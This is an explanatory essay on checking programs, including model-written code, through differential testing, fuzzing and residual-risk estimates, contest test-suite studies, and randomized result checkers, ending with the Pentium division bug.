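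Majority votes among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. This fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. Using different programming languages helped slightly, and using different prompts made almost no difference. A verifier who asks a model for a reference implementation should therefore choose a different model from the one that wrote the candidate, if the verifier knows which model that was.

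These figures probably overstate how many errors a comparison would miss. Some tests are harder than others, so two programs can fail the same test for unrelated reasons. Shared failures can also be easy to see. On one problem, many programs ran out of time on the same large inputs, which a verifier would notice without a reference program. On another, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most relied on the same flawed idea. Comparing two of those programs would often have revealed a disagreement.

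It isn't clear whether stronger models will make better references for each other. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but they didn't test the largest models available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which mainly used multiple-choice questions, found instead that the errors of more accurate models coincided more. Perhaps code is different in this respect, but the tasks in the two studies differ too much to tell.

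Some methods for choosing among model-written programs rely on correct programs agreeing and wrong ones failing in different ways. For this reason, *UCoder* (2025) favors the largest group of programs that behave alike. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen on cases where that assumption fails, which they call the "popularity trap". In these cases, several models converge on the same plausible but wrong program, and the vote discards a correct minority.

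### When a disagreement proves nothing

When a task has several right outputs, such as equally short routes, two correct programs can disagree. The bound d + a still holds, because a right output and a wrong output for the same input always differ. But a verifier who treats every disagreement as a failure will reject correct programs, which reduces completeness without changing the soundness error.

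Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems from their study for this reason. A verifier can often instead compare a property that must match, such as the length of the route. It should compute the length from the route itself and check that the route uses real roads and visits every stop. Otherwise, a program could return an impossible route of the right length. If the order of the results doesn't matter, the verifier can sort both lists before comparing them. Results with decimal fractions need a tolerance for rounding.

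Other inputs have no right output. The C language standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest whole number that a variable can hold, so a compiler may do anything with them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that several compilers treated "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true, yet computed the largest number plus 1 as the smallest number, which is negative. A test program that depends on an undefined operation can print different results under different compilers even when none of the compilers has a bug.

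Even valid code can leave some choices to the compiler. Frama-C is a tool for analyzing C programs, and its developers' post *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes compilers that arranged certain data structures differently in memory. Each compiler followed its own convention, and none was wrong.

McKeeman's team checked for undefined operations only after a test produced a difference. Their system then regenerated the test with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded it if any check failed. They also discarded tests that crashed one of the comparison compilers, because they weren't trying to find bugs in those compilers. A verifier who discards such tests can claim a bound only for inputs that the reference can handle. To keep the bound for all of D, the verifier has to count each crash of the reference as a disagreement.

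### Random C programs and a verified compiler

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a generator that writes random C programs with only one possible meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith builds each program piece by piece and drops any piece that fails a safety check. It also replaces risky arithmetic with functions that prevent overflow. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, the tester suspects a bug in that compiler.

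Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. These bugs included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for instance, compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

Many of these faults were rare. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about 54 of a million random programs. By the zero-failure formula, a tester would need about 55,000 random programs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

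Unlike Knight and Leveson, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in the optimization stages, where each compiler represents the program in its own way. The checksum probably also made matching outputs less likely, since two different errors will rarely give the same number. Csmith also does little to test whether compilers follow the more obscure rules of the language, which is where I would expect compiler writers to share a misreading. The absence of shared errors is therefore good evidence that unrelated compilers rarely share optimization faults, but weak evidence that they rarely share faults in general.

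Csmith was also used to test CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Csmith found six errors in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, all of which silently produced wrong code. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 0 and 1. Two other bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the processor, which allowed a number too large for the 16 bits available. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught those. Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the optimization stages, which the proof did cover. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors.

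Regehr's blog reports two later rounds, each using a million random programs and comparing CompCert with GCC and another compiler, Clang. Neither round found any wrong code from CompCert, although one program exposed a bug in GCC. Since a million programs produced no visible errors, the rate of such errors is at most about three in a million for each version of CompCert tested, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the kind of programs Csmith generates, which don't look much like the ones people write. CompCert's author replied that Csmith had also helped him find cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. CompCert's proof doesn't rule those out, because it guarantees only that any output the compiler produces is right.

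### Production code and a formal model

For CompCert, the proof covers much of the compiler that people use. Amazon Web Services took another approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a software system. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes two implementations, a readable model in the proof language Lean and the production code in Rust. The developers can run the model, and they prove correctness and security properties about it. They use differential testing with random inputs to check that the production code matches the model, and property-based testing for parts of the code that have no counterpart in the model. Both the proofs and the differential tests exposed subtle bugs before release.

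In the bound, differential testing limits d (again to about three in a million if a million random requests agree), and the proofs help limit a. The remaining risk is that the model itself gives the wrong decision, since the proofs rule this out only for the properties they cover.

The random requests also have to be varied enough. Suppose a rule lets one of 1,000 users open one of 1,000 files, and the generator picks the user and the file uniformly. Only one request in a million should be allowed. A faulty program that refuses every request would still have a 37% chance of agreeing with the model on all of a million random requests. Its failure rate under this distribution is one in a million, so the bound is correct, but the program is useless. If the generator instead draws half its requests from those that the rule allows, it will expose the fault after two requests on average. Cedar's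 developers designed their generators to produce a balanced mix of inputs and to reach as much of the code as possible.

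## Fuzzing: searching for failures, and what it means to find none

Random tests can bound a program's failure rate, but they are poor at finding rare failures. Fuzzing is an automated search for inputs that make a program fail. Most fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to choose the next input. This makes them much better at finding failures, but their inputs are not independent draws, so the formulas that bound the failure rate for random tests don't apply when a fuzzer finds nothing.

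### The coverage-guided loop

The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), an influential fuzzer, works. When AFL compiles a program, it adds code that records which jumps each run makes from one block of the program to another. The fuzzer starts with one or more ordinary inputs and repeats four steps.

1. Pick a stored input and change it slightly, for example by deleting a character.
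2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input as a failure.
4. If the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, store the input so that later rounds can build on it. Otherwise, discard it.

A fuzzer that mutates valid inputs would soon find the range parser's crash on negative numbers. For example, deleting the first character of "4-7" leaves "-7". Drawing endpoints at random from 0 to 999 would never have produced that input.

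The fourth step matters when an input must pass several checks to reach a fault. Suppose a program reads four bytes, checks them one at a time, and crashes only on "BUG!". A uniform random input triggers the crash with probability 1 in 256^4, or about one in 4.3 billion. A fuzzer could instead start from "AAAA", set one random byte to a random value in each run, and always build on the last input it stored. Each run then has a 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024 chance of changing the first byte to B. That input passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. Each of the other three characters also takes 1,024 runs on average, so the fuzzer finds the crash after about 4,096 runs.

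If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, "BAAA" would reach no new code, so the fuzzer would discard it and never get closer. An untrusted prover who expects a fuzzer can hide a fault behind such a comparison.

According to the survey, AFL also tends to concentrate on inputs that follow common paths through the code, although many security faults are in code that rarely runs, such as error handling. A later version, AFLFast, makes more changes to inputs that follow rare paths, and it found crashes at a higher rate.

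Fuzzers still need an oracle. A crash is easy to detect, but a fuzzer can't detect that a parser has returned the wrong list unless it has a property to check or a reference program to compare against.

### Quicksort and the sorted list

A simple version of the sorting method quicksort takes the first item of a list as its pivot and compares every other item with it. It puts the smaller items before the pivot and the larger ones after it, then sorts each part the same way. For 100,000 different items in random order, this takes about 2 million comparisons on average. But if the list is already sorted, the pivot is always the smallest item, so each round removes only one item from the problem. The total is then

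99,999 + 99,998 + … + 1 ≈ 5 billion comparisons,

about 2,500 times as many. The output is correct in both cases, but the program may exceed its time limit on the sorted list.

A random order of 100,000 items is sorted with probability 1/100,000!, or about 10^-456,573. Other orders are slow too, but random draws will essentially never produce one nearly as slow. A verifier who draws random orders will therefore correctly conclude that the failure rate under this distribution is tiny. The program may still be slow for its users, because people often sort lists that are already in order.

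Coverage feedback doesn't help here, since the program runs the same code on a sorted list as on a shuffled one, only more often. A fuzzer could instead count comparisons and keep the lists that take the most. If the program keeps the items in each part in their original order, there is always a way to raise the count by moving a single item, unless the count is already at its maximum, so this search can't get stuck. Someone who knows how quicksort works can skip the search and try a sorted list.

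### Why a silent fuzzer gives no bound

A fuzzer violates both assumptions behind the zero-failure bound. Its inputs depend on earlier ones, and it produces each kind of input at a rate unrelated to how often that kind occurs under D.

Suppose a program fails on every list of more than 50 items, and such lists make up 30% of D. A fuzzer starts from a list of three items and adds, removes or changes one item at a time. A list of four items runs no new code, so the fuzzer discards it and goes back to the list of three. After a million runs, it has tried only lists of two, three and four items, and the program has not failed on any of them. Putting those million runs into the zero-failure formula would give a failure rate of at most three in a million, but the true rate is 30%.

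Real fuzzers make larger changes and would probably find this fault. But without knowing the program, the verifier can't tell which faults a particular fuzzer will miss.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A search that finds no failures can still teach us something. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to counting insect species in a rainforest. An ecologist can't list the species that nobody has caught, but if many species turn up only once in a large sample, there are probably more to find. In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and its species is the behavior it causes, such as the path it takes through the code.

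The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for this purpose, is

chance that the next input shows a new behavior ≈ (behaviors seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

If a million runs have shown five behaviors exactly once each, the estimate is 5 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10^-6. This works because exactly five of the million runs showed something that no other run did, so that is the chance that a run picked at random from the million is one of them. The next run has almost the same chance of showing something unique, because we will compare it with a million other runs instead of 999,999.

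If no run has failed yet, the first failure will be a new behavior, as long as the oracle can recognize it. The next input is therefore no more likely to cause a failure than to show a new behavior. For this reason, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that each run shows one behavior. Under the first assumption, the verifier could instead use the zero-failure bound, which after a million clean runs gives 3 × 10^-6 with 95% confidence. That is lower than the Good–Turing estimate of 5 × 10^-6 and has a stated risk of error, so Good–Turing adds little to a claim about failures. It is more useful for measuring how thoroughly the runs have explored the program. Two programs may both pass a million runs, but if 5 behaviors appeared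 exactly once in the first program and 5,000 did in the second, the second probably has much more left to discover.

The second assumption fails when testers treat each piece of code as a separate behavior, because one run passes through many pieces. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which four pieces of code have been seen exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The 100th run enters a long, rarely used part of the program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

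They count runs instead of pieces of code. Their estimate is the share of runs that reached at least one piece no other run reached. In the example, it rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped when the estimate fell below a chosen threshold would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

### The bias that searching adds

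Counting pieces of code makes the estimate too high, which errs on the side of caution, but guided search can make it too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as a fuzzer learns from earlier runs. In the "BUG!" example, no single change to "AAAA" can cause the crash, so the chance at the start is zero. Once the fuzzer has stored an input that begins with "BUG", the chance is 1 in 1,024 per run. An estimate based mostly on the earlier runs will miss this increase.

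*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. Böhme's earlier experiments were more encouraging. He ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate with more runs even though the search was guided. Lee and Böhme also report that their method reduces the error in guided fuzzing by up to a factor of ten. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee a bound, and the two biases work in opposite directions, so a verifier can't safely assume that the estimate is too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program's code a fuzzer can reach at all.

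Even a perfect estimate would describe the fuzzer's own inputs, not D. In the example with lists of more than 50 items, the fuzzer would soon have triggered the same few behaviors many times each. The Good–Turing estimate would then be zero, which would be correct because this fuzzer will find nothing new, but the program still fails on 30% of D.

The estimate is more reliable as a guide to how many runs the next discovery will take. If the next input shows something new with probability 5 × 10^-6, the next discovery should take about 200,000 runs. The wait grows as the easier behaviors run out. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, observe that a fuzzer can run forever but reaches new code ever more slowly, and suggest stopping when the rate falls below a threshold, such as ten new branches in 15 minutes. Extra machines may help less than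 expected. For example, if the three likeliest undiscovered behaviors have probabilities of one in a million, one in ten million and one in a hundred million, finding each one takes about ten times as many runs as finding the one before.

### Contest programs with known verdicts

To measure how well test inputs separate right programs from wrong ones, researchers need many programs already known to be right or wrong. Programming contests provide them. Websites like Codeforces publish problems, run each submitted program on secret tests with a time limit, and publish the verdict. Researchers can write their own tests, run the old submissions on them, and count how often the results differ from the official verdicts. A test suite can err by accepting a program that the website rejected or by rejecting one that the website accepted. The official tests are finite, so some "correct" programs in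 these studies may have faults that nobody has found.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tests for 11,690 problems from an earlier collection, CodeContests. CodeContests had produced most of its tests by changing existing inputs, much as a fuzzer does, but without making sure that the results were still legal. Of the 1.18 million of these tests that Wang and colleagues checked, only 67.1% met the rules of their problems.

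### How an invalid input condemns a correct program

Suppose the task is to find a number in a sorted list. A correct program can check the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the number, and repeat. A generator that doesn't sort its lists might produce [9, 2, 5], with 9 as the number to find. The program checks 2, moves right, finds only 5 and reports that 9 is absent. A reference program that scans the whole list finds 9 in the first position. Because the outputs differ, the verifier rejects the first program, even though the request specified a sorted list.

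Extra tests make this worse. If 1% of inputs are invalid and a correct program fails on each of them, it passes all 98 tests only 37% of the time.

The remedy is a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules before anyone runs the submission on it. In Wang and colleagues' system, one language-model agent writes a generator for each problem, with about 20 commands for producing inputs of different sizes and kinds. Another agent writes the validator, and the first agent revises its generator until every input passes. Running the same commands with new random seeds gives as many tests as the user wants. The system derives each seed from a hash of the command, so anyone can reproduce the tests. If the prover is untrusted, the verifier should add a secret random label to each command so that the prover can't generate the tests in advance.

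Wang and colleagues evaluated both sets of tests on 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, mainly because of invalid inputs and the lack of special checking code for problems with several right answers. They counted a problem's tests as reliable if they accepted at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. The new version had reliable tests for nearly twice as many problems as the old one. Even the smallest new version had reliable tests for over 80% more problems than the old collection, with about 25 tests per problem instead of about 100.

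The validators can be wrong too. The system runs each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which catches some validators that are too strict. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect a validator that fails to check one of the rules.

### Building tests that separate right from wrong

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put more effort into choosing a validator in *AutoCode*. A language model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then writes three candidate validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. One of their tasks is to find two perpendicular line segments of at least a given length inside a square grid. In a grid with a side of 4, the required length can be 5 but not 6, because the longest possible segment, the diagonal, is about 5.66. A validator that checks only the range of each number would accept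 both lengths.

Their generators list all small inputs, draw large random inputs along with extreme values, and build inputs that make particular slow algorithms take as long as possible. The sorted list for quicksort would belong to the last group.

Zhou and colleagues compared their tests with four earlier suites, including TACO and HardTests, on 7,538 problems. They used 26 human submissions per problem, half of them correct.

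| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five suites rejected correct programs more often than they accepted wrong ones. Of the four earlier suites, the original CodeContests accepted the fewest wrong programs, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Its invalid inputs probably made many programs fail whether or not they were correct, so its low rate of accepting wrong programs is weak evidence that its tests find real faults.

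AutoCode accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones on 720 more recent problems, for which language models wrote the programs. Zhou and colleagues used a newer model to write these tests, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Removing any one of the three kinds of input raised the acceptance rate for wrong programs by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the kinds overlap considerably.

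These rates are averages over programs that people or models wrote to solve the problem. A prover who writes programs to pass the tests could get wrong ones through much more often. In the second experiment, only a quarter of the programs were correct, so about 4% of those that passed were wrong.

### Generators with a proof

Xie and colleagues prevent invalid inputs more strictly in VeriContest, a benchmark that uses formally verified programs. Each problem has a precondition, a formal statement of which inputs are allowed. For one problem about searching a sorted list, the precondition requires the list to be in order and to contain at most 100,000 numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion.

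A language model writes the generator and a proof that every input the generator produces satisfies the precondition. Verus, a proof tool, must accept the proof before anyone uses the generator. Unlike a validator, which checks inputs one at a time, the proof covers every input the generator could produce. In the sorted-list problem, Verus would reject any such proof for a generator that could output [9, 2, 5].

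The guarantee depends on the precondition being right. Two experts reviewed each precondition and agreed at first on 993 of the 1,006. The other 13 all needed correcting, so even simple input rules are easy to get slightly wrong. The proof also doesn't make the tests thorough, since a generator that always returned an empty list would satisfy the precondition. Xie and colleagues therefore had the model write special modes for likely mistakes, such as mishandled duplicates and numbers too large for the program's variables.

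### Inputs written to break one program

Codeforces also lets contestants "hack" each other's programs by reading the code and submitting an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language-model agent. The agent reads the submission, guesses where it might fail, and tests the guess by running the program on small inputs. It can also calculate how many steps the program would take in the worst case. It then writes a generator for an input that should cause the failure. An attack succeeds only if the input passes the validator, a trusted solution handles it correctly, and the submission fails.

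The agent searched for failing inputs for submissions that the official tests had rejected but the CodeContests+ tests had accepted. Using DeepSeek V3.2, it found one for 64.8% of them, or 23.8% with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. So even the best version of the agent found no failure in about a third of the submissions, although all of them were known to be wrong.

This gives a rough idea of how much a failed search lowers the chance that a program is wrong. Suppose half of a supplier's programs are wrong, and the search flags 65% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. A program that survives the search still has about a 26% chance of being wrong. The programs in this experiment were unusually hard targets because they had already passed other tests, and newer models would probably do better. But a supplier who deliberately hides a fault would make the search harder.

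Shi and colleagues then added the successful inputs to the tests for 2,000 problems. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with one right answer, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems that need special checking code. If these figures include the programs that the agent had attacked, part of the gain is automatic, because the inputs were written to break those programs.

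The results for newly generated solutions are better evidence that the inputs work on other programs. Shi and colleagues ran the stricter tests on solutions from several models, and between 2% and 7% of those that had passed the original tests now failed. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate, for example, fell from 83.3% to 81.6%. Among human programs with a "correct" verdict, the pass rate fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, so most of the new failures are probably real faults.

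Their experiments also directly support the explanation for CodeContests' low rate of wrong acceptances. When they removed invalid inputs from one set of tests, the share of wrong programs rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

### Dividing effort between sampling and searching

A verifier with a limited number of runs should first decide what failure rate it needs to rule out, then set aside enough runs to do that and use the rest to search for failures. Suppose it has 100,000 runs and wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the program fails on at most one input in a thousand drawn from D. This takes 2,996 independent draws, which leaves about 97,000 runs for fuzzing, worst-case inputs and attacks based on the program's code. Using every run for sampling would lower the bound to about three in 100,000 but almost certainly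 miss the sorted list and the input "BUG!".

Searching first makes sense because a counterexample may make the sample unnecessary. Passes from the search don't count towards the 2,996. If the search finds no failure, the verifier draws the sample with a fresh seed. If the prover repairs the program, the verifier starts both steps again.

One valid counterexample disproves the claim "correct on every input", but not the claim "wrong on at most one input in a thousand". The verifier should therefore decide beforehand which failures will lead to rejection even if the sample passes. A reasonable choice is any failure on an input a user might plausibly send, such as a sorted list. The verifier can also add such inputs to D before drawing the next sample, so the bound covers them.

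The Good–Turing estimate can help the checker decide when to change the search. If the estimate is 5 × 10^-6 per run and 50,000 runs remain, the chance of seeing anything new is only about 22%, so it may be better to try different starting inputs or examine the code more closely.

The right division also depends on who will choose the inputs. If ordinary users will send inputs much like those in D and can tolerate an occasional error, more sampling is worthwhile. If an attacker can choose the inputs, most of the budget should go to searching.

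## Programs for which random checks cover every input

A verifier who samples and then searches can still miss a fault that affects a single input. This matters much less for some functions, mostly algebraic ones, because simple equations relate their correct answers on different inputs. A wrong answer violates a known fraction of those equations, whatever the prover does, so a few random checks can support a claim about every input.

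### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way to check a product that somebody else has computed. Suppose the prover claims that C = AB. The verifier draws a column r of n random zeros and ones, and compares

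A(Br) with Cr.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications. The verifier multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and C by r. When n is 1,000, these three products take 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the prover gives [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The checker draws r from four equally likely values.

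| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The check catches the error exactly half the time, and it catches any wrong matrix, of any size, at least half the time. Suppose C is wrong in column j of some row. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in that row by the error, which isn't zero. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values. Twenty independent rounds leave a soundness error of at most 2^-20, about one in a million, and still take only 60 million multiplications.

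The verifier can also draw the entries of r from a larger set. If they are random whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, a wrong C has at most a one in a million chance of passing, so a single round is enough. Recomputing one randomly chosen entry of C would be a much weaker check, since it would have only a one in a million chance of finding a single wrong entry in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

The prover must commit to C before the verifier draws r. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 1) could submit [[19, 22], [44, 49]], which has two wrong entries but the correct row sums.

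### Checkers that run with the program

Freivalds's method is a result checker, a procedure that decides whether one output is right for one input and is simpler than computing the output. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) generalized this idea to the program checker, which receives a program P and an input x and may also run P on other inputs.

1. If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability close to 1.
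2. If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with probability close to 1, whatever P returns on other inputs.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong somewhere else, the checker may give either verdict, so it can use P's other answers as evidence about P(x). For example, the coin-toss protocol for graphs checks a program's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic by running the program on renumbered copies of the graphs.

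The checker also has to do less work than it would take to compute the function. Otherwise, it could contain a second implementation, which might share the program's mistakes. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains a similar rule for testers. If the tester's own work, not counting its calls to the program, takes less time than any correct program for the function, the tester can't be computing the function directly.

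A checker of this kind examines the inputs users actually send, so the verifier doesn't need to guess an input distribution D. However, it adds work to every call, and when it rejects an output, the user knows something is wrong but still has no answer.

### Testing a linear function

For some functions, the user can get the right answer from a faulty program. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, combine two procedures. The first tests whether the program is right on most inputs. If it is, the second uses it to find the right answer on any input.

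The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y.

The earlier example, which multiplies x by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101, is linear if additions also keep only that remainder. The modulus 101 keeps the arithmetic short, but a modulus used in cryptography can have hundreds of digits, which makes it impossible to try every input.

To test a program P, the verifier draws x and y at random, runs P on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. It repeats this with new draws. Each run needs a fresh copy of the program, because a program that stores earlier inputs could adjust its answers to satisfy the equation.

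Let η be the probability that the equation fails. A theorem states that if η is below 2/9, P matches a single linear function on all but at most a share 2η of the inputs. This function's value at x is the value that P(x + r) − P(r) gives most often over all r. Proving that the function is linear is hard, but the bound 2η is easy to derive. If P(x) differs from the most common value, the equation fails for at least half of the possible r. Since the equation fails with probability η overall, the share of such x can't exceed 2η.

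If the equation holds in all 2,996 rounds, the zero-failure bound gives η ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence, so P agrees with some linear function on at least 99.8% of inputs.

It might be the wrong linear function. A program that multiplies by 8 passes every round, and so does one that always returns 0. Warmbrand describes a second test, the neighbor test, which rules these out. The verifier draws a random z and checks that

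P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7.

A program that multiplies by 8 fails this check every time. The verifier needs the value f(1) = 7 but not the ability to multiply large numbers.

Warmbrand gives exact numbers of rounds for a harder function, which multiplies x by y and keeps the remainder after division by R. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 99%, the verifier needs about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 192 of the neighbor test, or roughly 21,000 runs of the program. The right verdict is to pass programs with a failure rate of at most 1/864 and fail those with a rate of at least 1/16. Programs in between may get either verdict.

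### Recovering the right answer on every input

Passing these tests gives only an average-case bound, like the other bounds on a failure rate. A program that is wrong on one input among 10^300 will pass, and an attacker who knows that input can still use it.

Self-correction removes this weakness. To compute f(x), the user doesn't run P on x. Instead, the user draws a random r and computes

P(x + r) − P(r).

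If P(x + r) and P(r) are both right, linearity makes their difference equal to f(x). Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random, though they depend on one another. If P fails with probability at most ε on a uniformly random input, then each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and at least one is wrong with probability at most 2ε. So for every x, the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

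In the earlier example, the program returned 0 for x = 20 instead of 39. If it is right on the other 100 inputs, the corrector returns a wrong answer for x = 20 only when r is 0 or 20, because those are the only values that make it run the program on 20. It returns the right answer for the other 99 values of r.

The user can repeat this with new draws and take the most common result. With ε = 0.01, one round is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority of 11 rounds is wrong less than once in 30 million attempts. Eleven rounds take 22 runs of the program instead of one.

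The failure rate therefore needs to be small only under the uniform distribution, which the verifier can easily sample. An attacker may choose x after studying the program, as long as the user draws r afterwards and keeps it secret until the runs are over. The guarantee applies only when the program is run through the corrector, so someone who runs the program directly on 20 will still get 0. The guarantee also depends on the earlier test having correctly found that the failure rate was low. Repeating the correction doesn't reduce the risk δ that the test was wrong.

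Multiplication needs a slightly longer formula, because both numbers have to be random. The corrector splits x into random parts x1 + x2, and y into y1 + y2, and uses

xy = x1y1 + x1y2 + x2y1 + x2y2.

To multiply 20 by 7 and find the remainder after division by 101, the checker might randomly split 20 into 50 + 71 and 7 into 90 + 18, since these sums leave remainders 20 and 7. The program's four products, 56, 92, 27 and 66, add up to 241, which leaves remainder 39. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4, so the most common result over repeated random splits soon settles on the right answer.

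In general, the answer for x must be easy to compute from the answers on inputs that each look uniformly random, whatever x is. Warmbrand lists several other functions with this property, including modular exponentiation, which much of cryptography uses, and multiplication of matrices and polynomials in modular arithmetic.

### The Pentium's division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) explains that the processor works out a quotient one digit at a time and looks up each digit in a table. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. Intel blamed a script that had copied the table incorrectly, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake that left out 16 entries, only five of which cause errors.

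The Pentium made about one error in 9 billion divisions of random numbers in double precision, the usual format for scientific work. Intel estimated that an average user would see an error once in 27,000 years. But the failure rate depended heavily on the inputs. When Pratt subtracted one millionth from whole numbers below 100 and divided the results by one another, as in 4.999999 / 14.999999, about one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. That is over 20 million times the rate for random numbers. Intel eventually agreed to replace all the faulty chips, which it estimated would cost $475 million.

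Random testing could have found the fault. The Pentium took about 75 minutes to do 9 billion divisions, so under four hours of random divisions would have given a 95% chance of seeing an error. According to *UNDOCUMENTED CORNER*, a magazine column from the time, Andreas Kaiser read about the fault on an internet forum, computed roughly 25 billion reciprocals of random numbers, and posted the failures he found. Pratt points out that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable won't write a test for it, but random inputs may reach it anyway.

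A result checker would have caught the Pentium's division errors as they happened. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplied the result by 3,145,727. This should give back 4,195,835, apart from rounding, but the Pentium gave 4,195,579. The check takes one multiplication and one comparison. It works for every pair of numbers without random draws, provided the multiplication is correct.

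Rounding limits how small an error the check can detect. Even a correct processor rounds the quotient, so multiplying it by the divisor may not give exactly the original number, and the checker has to allow a small difference. Pratt estimated that his count of wrong quotients missed about 600 because their errors looked like ordinary rounding.

Engineers also found a way to get right answers from the faulty chip. The errors occurred only when the leading binary digits of the divisor lay just below one of five values. Multiplying x and y by the same number doesn't change x / y, so Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler wrote code that recognized dangerous divisors and scaled both numbers before dividing. For example, 3,145,727 is about 1.4999995 × 2^21, just below the dangerous value 1.5. Multiplying by 15/16 changes the 1.4999995 to about 1.406, which is safe. Pratt reports that the Pentium never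 divided incorrectly with this precaution.

This workaround depends on knowing where the fault is, but a random multiplier, as in self-correction, could work without that knowledge. The five danger zones together cover about 0.5% of possible divisors, so the scaled divisor will usually fall outside them, and the corrector can take the majority answer from several multipliers.

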